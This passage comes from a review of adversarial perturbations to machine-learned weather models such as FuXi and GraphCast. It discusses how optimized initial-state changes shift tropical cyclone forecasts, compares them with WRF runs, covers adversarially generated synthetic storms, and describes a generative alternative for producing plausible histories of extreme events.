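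For Typhoon Chanthu, δ moved the five-day position by more than 1,400 km in both models. The forecast changed slightly less in WRF, but the pattern of change developed in much the same way. Across the 12 cases, the optimized perturbations changed both models' forecasts more than random noise of the same size, a mixture of that noise and the optimized perturbations, or the errors of an earlier forecast. The agreement between the models is more interesting because Kasteleyn and colleagues found FuXi's forecasts to be the least balanced of those they tested.

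A broad perturbation of realistic size, optimized in a learned model, can therefore have a large physical effect without any balance constraint. Pu and colleagues also claim that the WRF runs confirm the perturbations' physical optimality, but the evidence does not support this. They did not compute an optimal perturbation in WRF, and noise that is uncorrelated from point to point is a weak baseline because much of it dies out. Their perturbations also only had to change the forecast in any direction, whereas an attack must produce a particular false result. The filter had already removed the perturbations' short waves, their most suspect part.

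### Generating tropical cyclones

Froelich and Engelke use adversarial optimization to produce synthetic tropical cyclones for study. They build on Whittaker and Di Luca's heat-wave experiment, which penalized the size of δ but not its imbalance. Froelich and Engelke's attacks on GraphCast steered the storms well but blurred them.

Training on squared error blurs forecasts, so they repeated the attacks on a version of GraphCast fine-tuned with a loss that preserves small-scale detail. That version makes sharper forecasts, yet the attacks still blurred the storms. This may be because a target that concerns only the track does not penalize blurring, or because the altered input lies outside the conditions in which the network learned to produce sharp storms. Adding intensity to the target would help distinguish these explanations. Froelich and Engelke look for a remedy in the tendency of neural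 networks to favour broad patterns over fine ones, and in its connection with adversarial examples.

Generative models can avoid the optimization. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) uses a video version of cBottle that generates 66 hours of weather at once, in twelve frames, and can hold the last frame fixed. Given an extreme event as the last frame, it produces many different histories that could have led there. The paper points out that optimization explores only a narrow neighbourhood of one initial state. An attacker or a forecaster needs that narrow search, because both need to know how much today's forecast depends on small errors in today's analysis, which can't be learned from a history that starts from quite different weather.
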